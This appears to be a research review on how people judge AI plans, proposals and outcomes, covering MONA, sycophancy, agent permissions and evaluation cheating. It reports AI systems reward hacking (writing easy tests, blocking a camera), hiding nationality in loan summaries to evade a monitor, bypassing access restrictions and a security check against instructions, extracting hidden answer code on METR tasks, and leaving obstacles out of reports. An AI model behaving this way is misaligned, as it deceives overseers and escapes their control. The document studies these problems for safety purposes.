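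The researchers suggest using the system as a reward model for an AI that generates research ideas, but such an AI could learn to exploit the system's preferences. They identified 289 features that often distinguish the ideas the system picks from those it rejects, such as a focus on a specific application. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when the better idea had more of the feature and 69% of the time when the worse one did. For one feature, having detailed methods tailored to a particular domain, these figures were 81% and 62%, so an AI trained to score well could make its ideas sound more specialised without making them better.

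*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat much larger ones at comparing ideas. It also proposes using these models as reward models, but has too few experiments to show how well they would work in generating ideas.

### Plans for everyday tasks

Even researchers find research hard to predict, so these results may understate how well people usually judge plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people on more ordinary tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. An assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by then, wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into an action in a simulated environment.

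Some participants could edit the plan before the agent carried it out, and others had to accept it. Independently, some could check and correct each action during execution, which made four groups of about 60 people. For every task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

The researchers chose three tasks with flawed plans and three with good ones. The table covers the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions. The trust percentages are calculated from the study's scores for how often people trusted good plans and distrusted flawed ones.

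| Task | Plan quality (1 to 5) | People who trusted the plan | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Between 79% and 94% of people trusted each plan, whether it nearly always worked or never did. The currency plan looked sensible, but it put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out. The tutorial had explained this rule, but most people either missed the problem or didn't realise it mattered. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

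The trip to Japan failed for another reason: the plan was good, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Across all four groups, 235 of the 717 runs with a top-quality plan failed. In nearly all of these, the agent either got a detail of an action wrong or didn't produce a valid action. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but someone reading only the plan wouldn't see any that remained.

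This is also a problem for He and colleagues' measure of calibrated trust. It counts trust in the plan for Japan as correct, although that plan nearly always failed, and trust in the credit card plan as mistaken, although that plan worked more than three-quarters of the time. This happens because the measure is based on whether people recognised a good plan, and the quality of a plan was a poor guide to what this agent would do.

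### What people changed

Letting people edit the plans did not solve the problem. Of the 121 people who could do so, 104 edited at least one plan. Editing improved the currency plan slightly, raising its success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%, but on average it made all three good plans worse. For example, the alarm plan's success rate was 89% to 95% for people who had to accept the plan and 75% to 82% for those who could edit it.

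| What people could change | Successful runs, all tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| The actions | 53% |
| The plan | 47% |
| Both | 56% |

These overall differences were not statistically significant. Checking actions did raise the success rate for the trip to Japan from 6% to 23%, because people could see which itinerary the agent was about to choose. He and colleagues conclude that involving people in execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning. Involvement in either stage also made people less confident about that stage and required more effort from them.

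Participants saw one plan at a time, so the study doesn't show whether comparing two would have helped. The flaw might have been easier to spot next to a currency plan with separate steps for each transaction. Participants also had little to lose if they were wrong, since the money was imaginary and the bonus for each correct result was only 5 pence.

People who are shown a plan don't always use it to predict the result. For *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 12 people thought aloud while working with an AI writing assistant that produced a plan and then a draft. Four read the plan first and used it to help judge the draft, while three mainly used it as a reference when needed. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a comparison of two planning tools, one of which let users comment on specific parts of a plan and reorganise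 it. Such tools make a plan easier to change, but the user still has to know which changes would improve it.

### Training on forecasts

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that training an agent on people's predictions can be safer than training it on results, even when people predict outcomes this badly. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, builds on Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents.

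Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. In state $s_i$, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

MONA removes the sum over later rewards and replaces it with an overseer's forecast:

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. At each step, the agent acts and the overseer gives her estimate without looking at the consequences. The training algorithm then makes the action more or less likely, based only on $r^I + r^A$. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer approves of each step when she sees it.

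Judging proposals before they are carried out is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work together. In one experiment, a language model first wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received up to 1 point for writing valid and correct tests, and up to 1 more for passing them.

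Suppose the program has to recognise prime numbers. A varied set of tests includes both 7 and 8, and the agent can expect to pass 70% of them. If all ten tests use numbers that aren't prime, a program that always answers "not prime" passes them all. Both sets of tests are correct, so each earns 1 point. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the fraction of tests passed, for totals of 1.7 and 2 points, and so teaches the agent to write the easy tests. MONA gives both sets the same reward in the first step, so the agent has no reason to prefer the easy ones.

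Farquhar and colleagues trained Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced models that wrote easy tests and earned high rewards, but their programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The models trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. The feedback was the same in both cases, and nobody had to recognise the easy tests as a trick. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they acknowledge that this may have affected how it learned.

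MONA doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step. The agent could still write a program that recognises the ten test questions and prints the expected answers. It still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent could explain each action before she judges it, but warn that this could encourage such tricks. MONA limits the problem mainly by keeping each step small enough for her to evaluate.

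### When the overseer forecasts badly

A simpler experiment tested what happens when the forecasts are inaccurate. In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent is supposed to push one block into a hole. It gets 1 point per block and loses 0.01 points per step, and the episode ends when a camera detects a block going in. The agent can collect 2 points by using the first block to obstruct the camera and then pushing both blocks in. This scores higher than pushing in one block if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

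The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that does the task without cheating, then added random errors. An agent trained with MONA did the task as intended when the approval was accurate, but often failed when the errors were large. The researchers could compensate by letting the agent consider real rewards over several future steps, but with too many steps it learned to block the camera. Even with large errors, they could find a number of steps at which the agent did the task well without cheating.

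Random errors are easier to deal with because they don't consistently favour one kind of action, but the reviewers in Si and colleagues' study tended to overrate the AI ideas. An agent trained with MONA will learn to repeat any type of action that the overseer consistently overrates, and later results won't correct it. If she underestimates how often route B is slow, an agent trained only on her approval will keep taking B, while one trained on actual travel times would eventually switch to A.

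*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes a way to learn approval from examples. One model estimates the probability that an action is part of the intended behaviour, and another estimates the probability that it is part of a hack. Both learn from recorded trajectories, so the overseer's forecast would draw on what happened in earlier runs. This could correct her mistakes, but somebody first has to recognise the hacks in those recordings.

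MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with MONA to learn such a move. Partly for this reason, they advised developers in January 2025 not to use MONA on the AI systems of that time, and presented it as preparation for more capable ones.

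### Should the overseer see the outcome?

One way to improve an overseer's forecasts is to show her what a proposal leads to before she approves it. Liang and colleagues' chatbots became more helpful when the feedback came after a simulated purchase, but Farquhar and colleagues found a case where showing the overseer outcomes before approval made things worse.

In one experiment, an agent processed loan applications in two steps. It first wrote a summary that left out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time, so an agent that secretly used nationality could score higher. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. In one case, it described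 the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality hardly ever flagged the summaries. Agents trained with MONA did not learn to do this.

The researchers then changed how they calculated approval. They had a separate, fixed model make a decision from each summary, and rewarded the agent based on whether that decision was correct. The agent again started hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, even though training was still myopic.

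The two results are compatible, because seeing outcomes can help or harm depending on whether they are a better or worse guide to what people want than the overseer's forecasts. Liang and colleagues' simulated outcomes showed that a claim the customer had believed was false. In the loan experiment, the outcomes rewarded the use of nationality, which the designers wanted to prevent.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval, from the safest to the least safe:

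| Source of approval | Main concern |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how well she could finish the task herself after this action | Rules out anything she couldn't do |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rules out strategies she doesn't understand |
| A better forecaster, such as a prediction market, does this for her | It may predict that a hack will score well without telling her it is a hack |
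| She finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may lead her into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Prevents only hacks that depend on things the simulator leaves out |
| She observes the real outcome | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers expect the second option will often be the right choice, but they haven't tested the ranking in a realistic setting. The loan experiment is also weak evidence about approval itself. In one run, they accidentally reversed the monitor's signal and rewarded mentions of nationality. The results were much the same, probably because the model already tended to avoid mentioning it.

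### Comparing the two formats directly

No published experiment appears to have trained one reward model on people's comparisons of plans, trained another on their comparisons of the resulting trajectories, and tested both on the same tasks. The closest studies each lack part of this. Si and colleagues had people judge the same ideas before and after execution, but collected separate ratings and didn't train a reward model. The chatbot and loan experiments trained systems on feedback with and without outcomes, but the feedback came from AI models or automatic scoring.

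*Aligning Agents via Planning* compares complete trajectories rather than plans, despite its title. Both trajectories in a pair start from the same request and situation. A fair test of feedback on plans against feedback on trajectories would need this too. An experimenter could show two plans to one group of people and the two corresponding trajectories to another, then train a reward model on each group's answers.

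*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) mixes the formats within a single comparison. When a person takes over from a robot, the algorithm treats her movements as better than what the robot was planning to do next:

$$V(\text{correction})>V(\text{planned continuation}).$$

Here $V$ is the average value per timestep, so a correction doesn't score higher just because it lasts longer. Her correction is a recording, but the robot never carried out its plan, so she may have had to guess what the plan was. Suppose she grabs the robot's arm because it seems about to knock over a glass, when it was going to stop just short. The algorithm will then learn that stopping short of the glass was a mistake.

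## Reports from deployed systems

AI companies constantly collect human judgements, as users rate chatbot replies, approve commands, and interrupt agents that seem to be going wrong. No company appears to have published a comparison of the two feedback formats either. Reports about these systems can show whether the predicted problems occur outside experiments, but they are less useful for finding causes because companies usually change several things at once.

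The reports also tend to merge three uses of human judgement, in which mistakes have different effects:

| Use | Example | Effect of a wrong judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | A user gives a reply a thumbs-up | Very little on its own, but a mistake that many people make can teach the model a bad habit |
| Permission to act | A user lets an agent run a command | The agent can do damage immediately |
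| Evaluation | Testers prefer a new version of a chatbot | The developer may release a worse system |

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's language models. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

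According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

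A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 2 points above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering reply 4 points higher. If feedback has weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the candid reply leads by

$$2(1-w)-4w=2-6w.$$

Raising $w$ from 0 to 0.2 leaves the candid reply 0.8 points ahead. Raising it again to 0.4 puts the candid reply 0.4 points behind, and training then favours flattery.

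OpenAI's checks before release also relied on human judgement. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The automated tests generally looked good too, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem became clear only after two days of monitoring the release, including user feedback.

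OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the company used the same kind of judgement to train the model and to check it. If people like reading flattery, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and the change looks like an improvement when the model is also tested on their ratings.

A user who rates a reply has read all of it, but if it contains advice, she doesn't yet know what will happen if she follows it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (quoted in a 2025 post on OpenAI's community forum), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Similarly, customers of Liang and colleagues' chatbots became more satisfied as their true utility fell.

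The resemblance is only partial, because OpenAI did not report what happened to people who followed the model's advice. It also published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so the signal's contribution is unknown. Some users may enjoy agreement and never regret a high rating. Their ratings would then contain no forecast error, and the problem would be that they wanted something OpenAI didn't want to provide.

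### Approving plans and approving commands

The best public data on permission come from Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes software on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked by default before running commands or editing files. It can also present a plan for a whole task and wait for approval.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people think harder about plans, but it doesn't show that they judge them more accurately. A user might reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach or wants to add a detail, and in *Plan-Then-Execute*, most people trusted even a plan that never worked. Anthropic doesn't report how many rejected plans were flawed, how many approved plans failed, or how often users edited plans.

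Both percentages also describe judgements made before the agent acts, so the comparison is between long and short proposals, not between plans and recordings. A low rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and nothing else would still approve 99.9% of all commands.

To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action in place of the user. Its figures imply the following results:

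| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the total only to 89.6%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so their attention probably declined. They weren't working on their own projects, however, and may have been less careful than people with something to lose. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to make auto mode the default.

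It also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

The figures from the coding study show why poor permission decisions could still be useful for training. The testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, while ordinary users reject 3% of all requests. If the same people rejected dangerous commands at the first rate and ordinary ones at the second, 10,000 answers about each kind would contain about 1,360 and 300 rejections. A reward model could easily learn from this difference that dangerous commands are worse, even though these people would still approve about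 six of every seven of them. After 50 requests, the rejection rates would be 5% for dangerous commands and 3% for ordinary ones, so the model would have much less to learn from.

Attention may also decline when people review finished work rather than proposals. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post, summarises *Habituation at the Gate*, an analysis of over 11,000 reviews of code that AI agents had already written. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. They may have become careless, but the agents' code may also have improved.

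### From approving to interrupting

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

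In effect, these users have switched from judging proposals to judging what the agent has done so far. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that they are still supervising it. That is plausible, but other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more corrections. The default settings also pushed newcomers towards approving each action, so some people may have changed the setting only because they disliked it. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

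Users interrupted most often to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't measure how often users should have interrupted but didn't. People can also check software relatively easily by running it, so users may find it harder to supervise an agent this way in medicine or law.

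Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. When it stops, the most common reason, at 35%, is to offer a choice between approaches, so users already compare plans in ordinary use. Anthropic has published no data on which approaches users chose and how the work turned out. With such data, it could measure how well people compare plans, although it would not see how the rejected approaches would have turned out.

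People may have less chance to approve anything on the most difficult tasks. Anthropic estimates that a human is involved in some way in 87% of the actions in very simple tasks on its public API, the service through which other companies use its models, and in 67% of those in highly complex tasks. Both figures are upper bounds, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

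### Acting outside the permitted scope

An agent can also exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one test, it found a better way to train a small language model. Its users had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then posted the results to GitHub.

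OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. A person who reviewed the complete recording would easily have spotted the mistake, but too late to undo it.

This case is closely related to the plan-execution gap, though OpenAI doesn't mention anyone approving a plan. The model broke a direct instruction while following a conflicting one from the benchmark. An evaluator who hadn't read the benchmark's rules might have thought a plan to "submit the results as the benchmark requires" was harmless. Approving it would have been a forecast error, and the model could then have posted to GitHub without departing from the plan. If the plan had named Slack, an evaluator could easily have recognised the GitHub post as a departure.

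In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and deliberately bypassed a security check that had stopped it. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would approve of the result. Users who approve steps one at a time have to predict where the steps are leading. If they approve the whole plan instead, they have to trust the agent to follow it.

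OpenAI stopped using the model and built tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks the whole trajectory. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review what has happened. The user then decides whether to allow further steps based on a record of the earlier ones.

When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had caused trouble, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI chose the situations, ran the replays itself and gave no detection rate.

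A similar problem contributed to OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays an interview that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. In tests, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done.

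Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of the *Journal*'s article. A model that gives up whenever it meets an obstacle is safe but not very useful. A model that asks about every obstacle poses a safety risk if, as in Anthropic's study, people pay less attention the more it asks.

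These tests worked as intended, since OpenAI found the problem before releasing the model. They don't show that human feedback caused it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause.

Models don't necessarily get worse at staying within scope as they become more capable. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for security research. In graded runs without special safety instructions, it went out of bounds 0.07% of the time, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, according to company figures in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. These figures are for one specialised model on OpenAI's own test, and results may differ for other kinds of work.

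### How to score a model that cheats

A finished result can also look better than it is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

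The measured horizon depended mostly on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

To see how the results can differ so much, suppose the model makes ten attempts at tasks of the same length. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR leaves out the attempts with cheating (three out of six) and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same ten attempts would then put the model's time horizon below, at or above the length of these tasks, respectively.

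None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. But any cheating that METR missed counts as success, which raises the estimate. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which were already scarce. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

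This evaluation problem comes from an observation error. Someone who sees only that a program passed its tests will overrate a model that found out what the tests were. To correct the score, METR needed to know how the model had reached its answer, which a recording, unlike a test result, can show. But METR's post doesn't show that human feedback taught the model to cheat, or how often it cheats in ordinary use. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

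Evaluators who rely on a model's own account of its work can make a similar mistake. R&D World reports that OpenAI's system card (safety document) for GPT-5.6 acknowledged cases of cheating and fabricated research results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section on what the company calls blocker deception. According to a passage that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

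If later models cheat less visibly, it will be hard to tell whether they have improved. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour, since this suggests OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But METR says it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI discussed this in December 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for bad behaviour. Fixed tests allow comparison between successive models, but they cover only known risks, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. The agents can find new problems but can't measure how often those problems occur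 in ordinary use.
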